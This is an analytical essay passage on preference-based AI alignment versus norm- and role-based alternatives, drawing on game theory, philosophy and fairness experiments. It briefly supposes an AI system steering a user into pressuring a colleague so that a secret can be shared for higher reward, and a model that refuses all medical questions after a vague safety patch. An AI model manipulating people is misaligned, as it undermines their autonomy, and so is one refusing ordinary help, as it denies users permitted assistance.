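Voting seems to have value as part of something the voters are doing together, rather than as an activity they simply value, the way others value singing. To show the difference, Anderson imagines that officials burn the ballots without counting them. People who value singing can still do it in an empty room, but hardly anyone would go to a polling station to fill in a ballot they knew would be burned.

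A defender of preferences can amend the claim to say that voters value taking part in an election that counts. This amendment handles the fire case, but the preference is now for doing one's part in a joint action, and a voter can't tell what her part is without some idea of what the group should be doing.

Anderson reaches roughly this conclusion. She thinks the principle it is rational for a person to act on depends on who that person takes herself to be. Someone who sees herself as a separate individual will ask what she should do, given what everyone else is likely to do, while someone who identifies with a group will ask what *we* should do, and then do her share. For Anderson, committed action is action on reasons that it would be rational for the group to adopt, so she denies that it is a matter of satisfying the individual's preferences.

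### A game that altruism can't solve

Elections and prisoner's dilemmas are messy tests of this idea, because altruism can explain a good part of what people do in them. A game called Hi-Lo is cleaner. Two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low, and they always get the same payoff as each other:

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
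| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Standard game theory can't show that both players should choose High, even though it seems obvious that they should. Your best reply is to match whatever the other player chooses, so both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by switching alone. The other player is in the same position, because their best choice depends on what you will do.

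Suppose you think the other player will choose High with probability p. Your expected payoff is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so you should choose High if p is more than a third. Now suppose you also care about the other player's payoff, with weight w. Since the two payoffs are always equal, this multiplies every number in the table by 1 + w, and the threshold is still a third. Both equilibria remain even if you care about the other player as much as yourself.

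The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different approach, called team reasoning. As *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes it, a player first looks for the outcome that would be best for the group. If there is exactly one, she plays her part in it. In Hi-Lo, that means playing High. Individual reasoning becomes the special case of a team with one member. The theory doesn't need a group mind because, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* points out, the players still decide as individuals.

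Bacharach distinguished a team reasoner from a "team benefactor". As *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* explains, a benefactor is an individual who wants what is best for her team, while a team reasoner also looks at the problem from the team's perspective. In the prisoner's dilemma, wanting what is best for the team is enough reason to cooperate, because cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the other player does. In Hi-Lo, the benefactor considers team totals of 4, 2 and 0 instead of individual payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, but she still faces the same coordination problem.

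What if the other player isn't thinking as a team? Bacharach let the team's plan allow for this. Take the game theorist Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt, where two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both go after hares. If only one goes after the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8, an average of 4. Suppose each hunter is a team reasoner with probability q, and otherwise goes after hares. If the plan tells team reasoners to hunt the stag, the average payoff is

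9q² + 4 · 2q(1 − q) + 7(1 − q)² = 8q² − 6q + 7

This is better than the safe 7 when q is above 3/4. A hunter who cared only about his own payoff would hunt the stag only if he were at least 7/8 sure that the other hunter would too. So team reasoners will take a bigger risk for the joint prize, but they still hunt hares if they doubt each other enough.

### Evidence from experiments

*Testing team reasoning* cites Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) for the finding that virtually all players choose High. Their games paid each player 10 for matching on High, and either 9 or 1 for matching on Low.

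Some individualistic theories also predict this. If you expect the other player to pick at random, p is one half, which is above a third, so you choose High. If you expect the other player to have reasoned this way, you choose High with more confidence. This is cognitive hierarchy theory, which explains the choice without team reasoning. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments using coordination games where the two theories predict different choices. One experiment strongly favoured team reasoning and the other favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

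*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* considers another rival to team reasoning. According to the paper, the main problem with team reasoning is that it gives up game theory's basic assumption that players choose what is best for themselves given their individual preferences. A Stackelberg reasoner keeps that assumption and chooses as if the other player will foresee her choice and make the best reply. In Hi-Lo she expects a payoff of 2 from High and 1 from Low, so she chooses High for her own sake. In the prisoner's dilemma the other player's best reply is always to defect, so a Stackelberg reasoner defects, while a team reasoner cooperates.

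Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018), in *Team reasoning*, tried to get people to think as a team in the centipede game. Two players take turns to either stop, which favours whoever stops, or pass, which lets the total grow. Two selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last turn would stop at once, but real people usually pass for a while. The researchers compared a standard version with a probabilistic one that made a joint goal easier to see, and with one that presented the players as two footballers trying to score. Both changes increased cooperation, and an experiment in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup gave similar results. The football story may have made people think "we", but it may also have made each player more confident that the other would pass, which gives even a selfish player a reason to keep going.

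Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, call the theory a convincing solution to the puzzle of coordination and a compelling explanation of cooperation in social dilemmas. The case looks better for coordination, because altruism and reciprocity can account for much of the same behaviour in social dilemmas.

*The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (Levine et al., 2020) reports experiments on when people object to an action by asking "What if everybody did that?" In one story, a man in a fishing village is considering using a new, more effective hook. It does no harm if he alone uses it, but the fish will die out if too many people do. The researchers varied how many villagers would like to use the hook. Participants were less willing to accept his using it when many others were interested, and children's judgments followed a comparable pattern.

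In the researchers' model, people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same thing did it. Suppose the lake can survive five of these hooks. If two villagers want one, people imagine two hooks and plenty of fish, but if twenty want one, they imagine an empty lake. Someone who judged only by actual consequences would treat the two cases alike, however much she cared about the village, because the man adds one harmless hook in both.

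This finding comes close to Anderson's idea that people ask what "we" should do, and an altruistic weight can't explain it. But it is evidence about judgment, and people can disapprove of an imaginary fisherman without giving anything up. The finding also gives some support to defenders of preference-based learning, because Levine and her co-authors found the pattern in people's answers to short written stories, which are fairly similar to the prompts that RLHF raters see. A reward model might learn the same pattern if its prompts included the number of people who wanted to use the hook.

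### Demands, and reasons that don't count

Some shared reasons do not involve a team. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall discusses someone standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts and that pain is bad. That gives him a reason to reduce pain in general, so if staying would somehow prevent more pain, he would have the same reason to stay. You could instead demand that he get off. Darwall calls the reason this gives him second-personal, because it rests on your authority to make demands of him about your foot.

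The colleague who asks the user to keep his surgery secret, for example, has standing to decide who hears about it, and she is accountable to him if she tells. His request does more than inform her that disclosure would upset him. A third colleague who thinks the secret should stay secret can give her advice, but can't release her from her obligation to keep it.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described another way a promise can work. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. One of his examples is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. Suppose school A is better for the boy by 1 point, but school B is cheaper, which is worth 3 points to Colin. If he weighs all his reasons but gives the promise no weight, he picks B.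 If he gives it 4 points, he picks A, by 5 to 3. But if the savings were worth twice as much, he would pick B, by 6 to 5.

On Raz's account, doubling the savings should make no difference, because the promise excludes money as a consideration. Colin would switch to school B only if it became better for his son. Most parents are probably somewhere in between, and would reconsider if the fees meant losing the house.

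A utility function can reproduce Raz's pattern by multiplying the savings by zero while the promise stands. His account is still useful for designing a reward model because it predicts an interaction in which the promise switches off another consideration. A model that only adds up points for each consideration will get this wrong when the stakes rise.

### Fitting a utility function anyway

Nearly every argument in this line faces the same reply, that an observer can fit a utility function to committed behaviour too. In Hi-Lo, the observer can add a bonus t to a player's utility for doing her part in the best joint plan. Her expected payoff is then 2p + t from High and 1 − p from Low, where p is the probability that the other player chooses High. If t is above 1, she should choose High whatever she expects the other player to do. Sen conceded the general point in 1977, when he observed that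 anyone who chooses consistently will look like a maximiser.

Anderson's claim is too strong if "preference" means an all-things-considered ranking, because a team reasoner who has settled on High does rank it first. But Hausman also wanted preferences, together with beliefs and options, to *explain* choices, and Hi-Lo is a problem for that view. Two players can rank the outcomes identically and be equally unsure what the other will do, yet the one who reasons as a team has a reason to choose High that the other lacks. The bonus t obscures this difference, because a player has to work out what the pair should do to know which action earns the bonus, and that already tells her what to choose.

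The difference can lead to wrong predictions as well. Suppose an IRL program models a woman's cooperation with a teammate in a prisoner's dilemma as an individual best reply. It will infer that she puts a weight of at least one half on his payoff, and so predict that she will give up £1 whenever he would gain more than £2, even in matters unrelated to the team. If she is a team reasoner, she may not do this, and she may stop cooperating when the team breaks up, even if she is still fond of him. A program could learn this with a term for joint plans and data from before and after the break-up, but the designer would first have to suspect that such a term was missing.

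Darwall's point also still applies after a reward model has been fitted to the user's ranking. People are free to drop their own preferences, so if the user keeps the secret only because she prefers to, she can change her mind, but if she keeps it because her colleague has a claim on her, only he can release her. If she stopped caring, a reward model that tracked her ranking perfectly would change with it, whether or not he had released her.

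## The view that AI should be aligned with norms and roles

If an assistant's job is to satisfy the user's ranking, it should help her tell the manager her colleague's secret as soon as she stops caring about keeping it. Many people would want the assistant at least to point out that the colleague asked her not to tell. A good human assistant would probably do the same, because keeping quiet about other people's health is part of the job, whatever the boss prefers. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems should be aligned with shared norms, or with the standards of their roles, and treat preferences as evidence about those standards.

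### How much of the field relies on preferences

Tan and colleagues break the preferentist approach into four claims. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. The second is that rational agents, human or artificial, maximise expected utility. The third is that an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that one that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third.

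In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common these assumptions are. They took four highly cited papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a cursory way. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles, and only 3% gave a "thick" account, which describes a value within the social life of the people who hold it.

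These percentages describe a particular corner of the field. All four starting papers are about training on human preferences or building a helpful assistant, so the papers that cite them were always likely to use preferences. The 3% is also soft, because annotators agreed on whether an account was thick or thin only 53% of the time. They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. (Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85% too, but the figures they list for the individual questions average about 70%.)

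Researchers sometimes leave values undefined deliberately. The InstructGPT paper, one of the four starting points, states that its procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. That claim is modest and clear, but problems arise when people assume that a machine aligned with preferences is therefore aligned with values. Li (2026) questions this assumption in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief for the Technical University of Munich.

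### Where preferences come from

Tan and colleagues object mainly to treating preferences as basic. A preference records only that one option is better than another. People usually form preferences using richer concepts such as honesty or kindness, which both describe and evaluate an action. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide.

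In the confidence case, the user might first evaluate the two responses separately for loyalty to her colleague, where keeping quiet is better, and for usefulness to the team, where telling the manager is better. Next she commensurates the values, which means working out, if she can, how much each counts in this situation, and then she decides.

The earlier stages help with options that nobody has compared yet. Suppose the assistant could also suggest that she ask the manager, without giving a reason, for a flexible spring schedule. The assistant couldn't rank this third option just from knowing that she ranked silence above telling. If it knew that she puts loyalty first and the team's plans second, it could predict that she would like the third option best.

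Tan and colleagues consider the reply that a reward model can learn loyalty and usefulness as features and then weigh them. They answer that many evaluative concepts aren't simple features. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action served that goal. This answer is weaker than it was in 2024, because language models have become much better at that kind of inference. But being able to make the inference doesn't guarantee that a model trained on choices alone will rely on the right concept.

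### Adding more social information

A developer could keep preferences as the target and try to make them more social, for example with recursive utilities, which put one person's utility inside another's. Tan and colleagues think this helps only in part. For example, a woman whose family and neighbours all believe that wives shouldn't work may come to prefer staying at home. A recursive utility function can represent the effect of their opinions on her preferences, and it may predict her choices very well. But if she asks an assistant whether to apply for a job, the function gives no guidance on whether to go along with that influence. She would have had different preferences among different neighbours, and Tan and colleagues argue that choosing between those preferences and her current ones takes a further view about which social influences are appropriate.

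Another candidate is a reward model that reads the context. Tan and colleagues accept this for systems with a limited scope. They worry about a system that operates across many contexts and maximises the total:

U = Σ R(s_t, c_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, and c_t is the context, such as the user's current instructions. Suppose the best available response earns 1 point while the secret must be kept and 3 points after the colleague has given permission to share it. The system can then gain 2 points by getting him to give permission, perhaps by having the user pester him. The 2-point difference could even be an accident of fitting, since comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine it.

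This matters little for a chatbot trained on single replies to fixed prompts, since it cannot choose its prompt, but it matters more for an agent that works for someone over weeks. Tan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a context but treat outcomes in different contexts as incomparable, so that the systems have no reason to steer people from one context into another. They admit that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

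### The good assistant

Instead of preferences, Tan and colleagues propose aligning a narrow system with the standards of its task and a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch of what this ideal might involve, a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what the user wants. When a choice is hard because the options are good in very different ways, it helps the user understand them and leaves the decision to her. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people's preferences and values, and may refuse to help her harm them.

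That last part gives the colleague a standing he doesn't have if the assistant simply serves the user's ranking. But the ideal leaves a lot open. Two people could agree that the assistant should respect his wishes and still disagree about whether it should refuse to draft a message to the manager or draft one with a warning. Tan and colleagues don't claim to settle such questions, and want the people affected to negotiate the standards.

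They also argue that RLHF already does something close to this, since its raters apply standards such as helpfulness rather than reporting their own tastes. In their view, developers have been training models to fill a role while describing this as alignment with preferences.

The role-based alternative can still learn from human judgments, often from the same pairwise comparisons used in preference-based learning. One difference is what the developer counts as an error. A rater might love office gossip but vote for the response that protects a colleague's secret, because she thinks a good assistant would protect it. Her vote misreports her personal tastes if the developer wants to learn those, but it is the right data if the developer wants to learn what a good assistant does. If most raters turned out to be careless about medical privacy, a developer trying to align the AI with its role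 could conclude that they had judged badly and look for better judges.

Hausman's all-things-considered rankings bring the two views closer, because the gossip lover may well rank silence first once she has weighed everything. The views still disagree about how much authority her ranking has over what the assistant should do. If her ranking is the target, it can't be mistaken about that, but her opinion about the standards of a role can be mistaken.

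### What applause is for

Some rules, such as a ban on using phones in a theatre, regulate things that people could do without the rule. Others, which philosophers call constitutive, partly create the activity they govern. Nobody could castle without the rules of chess, and clapping at the end of a play would be just noise without a shared convention that it shows appreciation.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences can't represent this difference and so reduce social meanings to private utilities. (Tan Zhi-Xuan also led the critique of preferentism described above.) Their examples include applause and bowing. An economist can explain applause by assuming that people find following the norm intrinsically rewarding, or that showing respect brings them some benefit. Edelman and colleagues think both explanations miss that people understand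 themselves to be expressing appreciation in the way their community does.

The difference can affect predictions. Audiences at performances for deaf people often wave their hands instead of clapping. Somebody who understands the point of applause will wave too, but a reward function for clapping predicts that she will clap. A designer could reward "showing appreciation in the local manner", and Edelman and colleagues accept that economists can write utility terms for norms and roles. In that case the designer has supplied the meaning by describing the reward well. A reward model built from a language model has probably learned a lot about deaf audiences from its training text, so the objection applies more strongly to hand-written formulas than to RLHF.

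Edelman and colleagues also argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to filter out choices that people make because of addiction, bias or poor information. But they need some idea of what a good choice is to decide which ones to filter out, and preferences don't provide it.

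The same goes for designing the questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher would ask about cases where honesty conflicts with kindness, or where keeping a promise requires a sacrifice. Choosing these cases already requires some understanding of integrity. Edelman and colleagues think this suggests that skilled users of preference methods have been relying on thicker ideas of value without admitting it. They are probably right, though a developer could admit this and still use preferences to store the answers.

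### Values written down as text

A developer can write in an AI model's constitution what applause is for, but Edelman and colleagues are not satisfied with this solution either. They use "values-as-text" for methods that describe values in ordinary language without specifying what values are or how they fit together.

Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful to users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, and each response is helpful in some sense. If the instruction doesn't relate helpfulness to learning or academic honesty, the model relies on patterns from its training. When it gets a case wrong, developers can't easily tell which principle it misread, and a patch such as "but be safe" may lead it to refuse all medical questions. Free text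 also allows slogans. A person who contributes "Family Values" to a public consultation may have a detailed view about child welfare or may just be showing which side she is on.

How much of this criticism applies in 2026 depends on the text. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpreting the words. A constitution that explains the purpose of its rules, as Anthropic's January 2026 version often does, gives more guidance than a bare list of principles, even though it has no courts. Anthropic also reports that training on documents consistent with the constitution reduced misbehaviour in tests, which suggests that text can work better than the criticism implies. But a model could misbehave less often and still resolve conflicts between principles inconsistently.

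### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which are structured representations of what a value or norm is for and how people justify it, as well as which things it ranks above others. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A thick model would likewise limit what counts as a value without choosing people's values for them.

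They describe several ways to set such limits. A model could admit only things that people regard as part of living well, which would exclude getting rich if money is just a means to something else. It could require a norm to have some connection to what a community accepts or enforces. It could test whether a value holds up from many standpoints, as honesty tends to. Or it could check whether a new value improves on an old one. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

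For the colleague's secret, a thick model might record the rule (don't repeat it), its purpose (people can confide in each other without losing control of what they have said) and who can waive it (the colleague). A program could infer from this record that telling the secret is acceptable if the colleague permits it, even if its training comparisons included only secrets whose owners wanted them kept.

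This approach depends on someone identifying the rule's purpose correctly. If the record stated that the rule exists to prevent embarrassment, the program might approve of telling the manager about an illness that isn't embarrassing. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

### Building a moral graph

One fairly detailed implementation is moral graph elicitation, a procedure that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues published in 2024. It collects values from members of the public and works out which ones an AI model should follow in a given situation. Edelman and colleagues, who include Klingefjord, use it as their main case study.

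A language model interviews each participant about a hard question, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing what to say to her. Asking people to vote on the advice would instead split them into those for and against abortion, and asking for principles might produce slogans. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they attended to whether the girl would have a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the decision to her own faith and conscience.

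The procedure records these objects of attention as the participant's values, which it defines as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". This definition excludes both slogans and considerations that matter only as a means to something else.

Participants then judge whether someone in a specific situation, such as the girl's, would become wiser by following one value instead of another. Each judgment becomes an arrow in a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that participants collectively regard as wisest in that situation.

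The result can differ from that of a simple vote. Suppose 45 of 100 people begin with value X, 35 with Y and 20 with Z. X would win the vote. But if most participants, including many who began with X, think that a person who moved from X or Y to Z would be wiser for it, the arrows lead to Z, which can then rank highest despite starting with the fewest supporters.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with a representative sample of Americans, and 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive agreement for a topic like abortion. But we can't tell from this whether a model trained on the winning values would give the girl better advice, since using the graph to write or select responses is a separate step.

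The interview may be a weak point. Edelman and colleagues criticise text-based methods partly because users may accept whatever an AI model suggests, and interview participants could do the same. A person who believes that scripture settles the matter may also feel that "faith and conscience" is a more liberal value than the one she started with. The high fairness rating suggests that few participants felt badly misrepresented, but people don't always notice when an interviewer has nudged them.

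Like RLHF, the procedure depends on human comparisons. Participants compare two values in a situation instead of two responses, and they judge which value is wiser instead of which response is better overall. A statistician could even fit a Bradley-Terry model to the arrows. The advantage over RLHF is that the data include some of the reasons, which a developer can read and a participant can dispute.

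### Learning to read a community

Moral graph elicitation looks for individuals' values and then works out how they fit together, whereas the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield starts from the group in her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*. She argues that societies depend on shared classifications of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, which institutions maintain. By institutions she means courts, legislatures and religious authorities, but also gossip and office conversations about who left the milk out. These processes shape what people prefer. According to the abstract for an earlier version of the talk, ICML's *Alignment is social*, societies don't achieve alignment by inducing "the same or average innate preferences" in everyone.

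Hadfield's best example is a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. Somebody later leaves a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker paid a dollar a box walks around the vase. She can imagine her employer docking her pay or telling others not to hire her, so she treats avoiding the vase as an unwritten term of her contract. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. A person who has it can work out what an unfamiliar community allows, largely by watching what its members punish.

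In the case of the colleague's surgery, an assistant with normative competence would ask how that office treats medical news. Telling the manager may be a small matter if people there openly discuss each other's operations and nobody minds, but not if people go quiet when someone mentions a colleague's illness.

Hadfield thinks constitutional training has the same fault as preference learning, because both put a fixed body of judgments into the model. A political constitution uses deliberately general phrases such as "due process", and it works only because judges with agreed procedures decide what those phrases mean in each case. She proposes training models to give justifications that hold up in debate, and having juries of ordinary people judge how models behave. She also complained that if there was a constitution behind Claude, it was secret. Anthropic has since published a new constitution,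 but outsiders still have no court in which to argue about what it means.

A member of her audience asked whether each person has a model of these norms in their head that developers could extract with RLHF. Hadfield agreed that people do, but said the norms keep changing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, views about wearing masks changed so fast that a model trained on judgments from the previous season would have been out of date. An assistant therefore needs to keep observing the community after training.

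This reply works against a reward model that stores a list of verdicts, but it is weaker against one that can read the current rules in its prompt or look them up. The developer would still have to train the model to notice those rules and give them the right weight, abilities that make up much of what Hadfield means by normative competence. Researchers have begun testing whether artificial agents can learn norms from behaviour.

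### Preferences that come from the situation

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, go further and try to explain behaviour without assuming preferences. In their theory, a person chooses by asking three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

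They model the mind as something like a language model that completes patterns it has absorbed from its culture. The person observes something, o, and produces a series of intermediate thoughts z₁ to z_K, each predicted from what came before. The action a is the last prediction:

a ~ p(· | o, z₁, …, z_K)

In one example, a pattern-completing network models what Alice does when she sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the natural continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the natural continuation is that she eats the banana. Nobody has to specify how much utility she gets from apples or how much weight she gives to Bob.

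In this theory, people can weigh advantages and disadvantages, but they do so because they have learned that it is appropriate in some situations. For example, a person choosing a mortgage compares the total costs, but she would seem odd if she made the same kind of comparison when choosing which friend's funeral to attend. Leibo and colleagues conclude that rationality is itself a norm, which varies between cultures and professions.

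If they are right, a person's stated preference about the secret depends on which role she sees herself in when a developer asks. She may favour silence when she thinks as a friend, and disclosure when she thinks as the person responsible for the spring schedule. An inverse reinforcement learning program without information about her role would treat the variation as noise around one underlying preference, which the theory implies may not exist.

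Leibo and colleagues accept that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts. They argue that their own theory is simpler because they don't have to choose utilities by hand and tastes emerge from experience. This doesn't seem to be a clear advantage, since a large language model contains billions of learned parameters, while Fehr and Schmidt's formula has two. Like utility theory, pattern completion as a general framework can also accommodate almost any behaviour after the fact.

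Leibo and colleagues aim mainly to explain norms between strangers, and they suggest that other theories may be better for friends, families and co-workers. Their theory may therefore be less suited to explaining promises and confidences, which mostly belong to those closer relationships.

### When the norm is a bad one

In an office where everyone expects a woman to take the minutes, an AI assistant that has accurately learned the office's norms will predict this expectation and, if asked to assign the job, will pick a woman. Tan and colleagues cite oppressive norms as a reason not to take socially shaped preferences at face value, but their argument applies equally to an AI system that follows whatever norms it finds.

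Hadfield answers that terrible value systems certainly exist and that dealing with them is a human problem. She considers it undemocratic for researchers to choose the good values and install them. She has a point about who should decide, but the assistant still has to choose someone to take the minutes this afternoon. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that norms can be arbitrary or harmful. Their theory explains why such norms persist but was not designed to identify which norms should persist.

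Edelman and colleagues offer more, because a thick model would record the justification for a norm along with the norm. If the only reason for having women take the minutes is that they always have, the model can flag that reason as weak. Similarly, they argue that a theory based only on preferences treats the abolition of slavery as a change in what people wanted, while a theory that represents reasons can treat it as progress towards a more general principle of dignity. But people who defend bad norms generally have justifications too, so someone has to judge which justifications are good. Tan and colleagues would leave that judgement to negotiation among everyone with a stake in how the AI system behaves, which raises familiar questions about how to combine the views of people who disagree.

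An assistant could also affect the norms it is trying to follow. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Damon Centola and others in which a minority that stuck to a new convention got the whole group to adopt it once the minority made up about 25% of the group. If a quarter of the people in an office let the same assistant assign their tasks, what it treats as normal might be enough to preserve an old custom or end it.

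### Interpreting a norm

Norms look easier to learn than values, because people state them and react visibly when somebody breaks them. But suppose the colleague collapses at work and a paramedic asks whether he has any medical conditions. The norm against sharing his secret has no exception for paramedics, yet almost everyone would tell this one without hesitating. To see why, the user has to know what the norm protects and what the colleague would want in an emergency. A critic can say that value learning was supposed to make this same inference, so switching from values to norms has saved no work.

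Defenders of norms can reply that the assistant has less to learn. It needs to know which exceptions people would accept to a rule about medical secrets, but not everything each of them wants from life. It can also consider several readings of the rule and ask a person when those readings conflict. That seems right for everyday cases, where people's expectations overlap heavily. In an unfamiliar case, the readings imply different actions, and choosing between them requires much the same understanding of human interests that a good value learner would need.

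Following human norms may also not be enough for a machine, because the norms depend on human limits. For example, anyone may write to their member of parliament, and the custom works because a letter takes an evening to write. An AI agent could send forty thousand different letters in the same time without breaking any existing rule.

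## Whether one ranking of options can express norms, promises and fairness

A reward model ranks responses by score. If that ranking is supposed to show what someone values, the order of any two options shouldn't change when others are added or removed. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer it after the café starts selling lemonade. Economists have long treated this as a basic requirement of rational choice, but many norms violate it because what they permit often depends on what else is available.

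### The last apple and the second-largest slice

The standard example comes from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the apple, and z taking the other apple when there is one. Her choices are:

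- from {x, y}, she chooses x
- from {x, y, z}, she chooses y

No single ranking produces both choices, because the first requires x to rank above y and the second requires y to rank at least as high as x. She breaks a rule economists call condition α, under which an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that still includes it. The rule sounds harmless. For example, if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, that runner must also be the fastest in Kenya.

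Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The guest's choices, for example, look inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know about her manners.

Sometimes a longer menu just provides information. In an older example, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a diner orders salmon when the choice is between salmon and steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves frog's legs. He may have inferred that a restaurant serving frog's legs can be trusted to cook steak well. His beliefs about the kitchen have changed, but his tastes haven't. The apple is a harder case because the guest learns nothing new about the first apple from the second.

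A similar guest, also Sen's, never takes the largest slice of cake and picks the second largest instead. Suppose the slices have sizes 3, 2 and 1:

| Slices on offer | She takes |
|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 2 |

She takes the smaller slice from every pair, so a reward fitted only to her choices between pairs ranks slice 1, the smallest, first. Suppose she slips one time in ten and the developer records each pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then put slice 1 about 1.6 points above slice 2, and slice 2 about 1.6 points above slice 3. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing each of the three slices is proportional to e^r, where r is the slice's score. This gives her an 81% chance of taking slice 1 and only a 16% chance of taking slice 2, the one she actually takes when offered all three. Recording more pairs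 wouldn't help, since the scores already fit the pairs fairly well.

The mistake gets worse if an assistant uses the scores to serve her. It would give her the smallest slice, although she might be delighted to be handed the largest. Sen's 1997 paper gives the example of a garden party where a guest would be happy if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to take it herself. She cares about who chooses the chair as well as which chair she gets. An AI system that learned from her choices would keep seating her in a less comfortable one.

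### Offers that could have been fairer

These examples are about table manners, but experiments with money show similar effects. The best known use the mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between two offers. One always gives 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the experimenters vary the other. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that how often responders rejected the 8/2 offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

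Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students, who believed they were playing against one another although a computer generated the offers. In a second version, with 45 participants, the researchers took away the proposer's control over which offer was made. These were the rejection rates for the 8/2 offer:

| The other possible offer (proposer/responder) | Proposer chose | Proposer had no control |
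|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |
| None (8/2 only) | 14% | 22% |

Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion formula can't produce the first column. Accepting the offer gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6α in every row, where α is how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and rejecting it gives her zero. She should therefore reject the offer in all four games if α is above a third, and in none of them if it is below.

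Part of the effect comes from what people think the proposer meant. The gap between the 5/5 and 10/0 rows is 42 percentage points when the proposer chose and 22 when the proposer had no control, so the alternatives still mattered without any intention behind the offer. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, similarly found more rejections when a person deliberately passed over a fair split than when a computer picked the unfair one. Rejection rates also vary between studies. According to Güney and Newell, 9% of responders rejected the 8/2 offer when the alternative was 10/0 in the original experiment, and 28% did in a later one by Matthias Sutter.

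A larger study, *Reciprocity models revisited*, used twelve sets of alternatives with 427 responders at the University of Hamburg. Responders rejected an 8/2 split 57% of the time when the alternative was an even split, 35% when there was no alternative, and 32% when the alternative was 9/1. When the proposer could have offered 10/0 or 9/1 as well as the even split, rejections fell from 57% to 50%. When the extra options were 7/3 and 6/4 instead, rejections rose to 62%. People seem to judge an offer against the whole range of possible offers, not just the fairest one. Neither of the two established reciprocity formulas the researchers tested predicted this pattern. The stakes were low, though, since the researchers paid only about one responder in ten.

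None of these responders broke condition α, because their own options were the same in every game. They could accept and get 2, or reject and get nothing. Only the proposer's menu changed. The experiments are therefore evidence against utility functions that depend only on who gets what, but a utility function that also depends on the proposer's alternatives could fit the results. To test whether people break condition α, experimenters have to change the menu of the person choosing.

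### Adding the option to take

In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, John List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. When dictators could only give money away, about 70% gave some. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only about a third gave anything. When they could take up to $5, about a tenth did.

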